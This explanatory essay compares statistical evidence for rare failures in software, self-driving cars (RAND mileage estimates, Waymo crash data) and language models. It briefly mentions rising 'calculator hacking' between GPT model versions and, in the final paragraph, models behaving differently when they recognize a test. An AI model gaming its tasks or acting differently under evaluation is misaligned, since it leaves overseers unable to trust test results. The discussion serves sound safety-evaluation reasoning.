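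Some engineers still think it pointless to demand failure probabilities for design faults, while others cite the 1993 argument to defend certifying software by good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither position. They also say they did not set a universal limit on what can be proved, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognizes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

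The argument that a design is free of faults is much weaker for language models. A model draws each token from a probability distribution that gives almost every token some chance, so there is rarely reason to think a harmful response has a probability of exactly zero. A predecessor's record is also a poor guide to a new model's behavior, as the rise in calculator hacking from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 showed.

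Limits outside the model can provide stronger evidence. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not allow claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more safety had to use separate mechanisms. Similarly, a developer can block an agent's access to a company's files, and if the block works, the agent can't delete them, whatever its disposition.

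### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety. The table gives the report's results at 95% confidence, with 80% power in the last column.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
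|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to deaths. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then.

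The death rate for human driving also changes over time, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, but note that allowing for its uncertainty would require even more miles.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, has now driven almost that many miles. Waymo's totals for its five metropolitan areas add up to 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The reductions in the next table are Waymo's own figures, and the one for all injury crashes comes from a separate company statement. The approximate counts are derived from these reductions.

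| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain any of these differences. With three serious crashes, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 7.75, or 13% of the human figure. An earlier peer-reviewed study of more than 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

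The main uncertainty is the human benchmark. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, and any remaining difference in roads or conditions could bias the comparison. Unreported human crashes would bias it against Waymo. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. But only a very large benchmark error could produce a 95% reduction.

Waymo has still driven too few miles to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of their requirement. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. Waymo's main comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so the 95% reduction doesn't show how much the death rate alone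 has changed. If that rate were really 80% below the human one, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that it is lower. The figure of 11 billion miles applies only to a much smaller improvement.

The calculation also depends on the cars and their use staying the same, as Lorenzo Strigini stressed in a discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A total collected over several years and cities reflects average past conditions, so it is less informative about the latest software.

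Detecting a change in Waymo's safety is harder than showing that Waymo is safer than human drivers. If an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, three earlier crashes would be too few to serve as a baseline for detecting the change, because the expected count in the reference window must be above nine. The 78 earlier airbag crashes are enough to detect a doubling within about 35 million miles of the update.

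AI developers could likewise monitor a more common behavior as a warning sign for a rare one, but only if the two rise together. Most developers lack an outside benchmark like human driving. They usually want to know whether a model is worse than its predecessor, and a doubling in the rate of a rare behavior is much harder to detect than the twentyfold difference between Waymo and human drivers.

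Serious crashes leave damage and injuries that people outside the company can see, and US rules require operators to report certain crashes to the national road safety regulator. Outsiders can therefore check the count, which is seldom possible with AI logs. The definition of an airbag crash is also fairly stable, although a company can change which outcomes it emphasizes. In June 2025, Waymo shifted its safety page toward the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025).

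Unlike aircraft software or a vaccine, a language model might behave differently when it is being tested, because it can often recognize a conventional test. A developer therefore can't assume that a million test prompts provide as much evidence about the model's behavior in deployment as a million ordinary interactions, even if the requests are equally varied.
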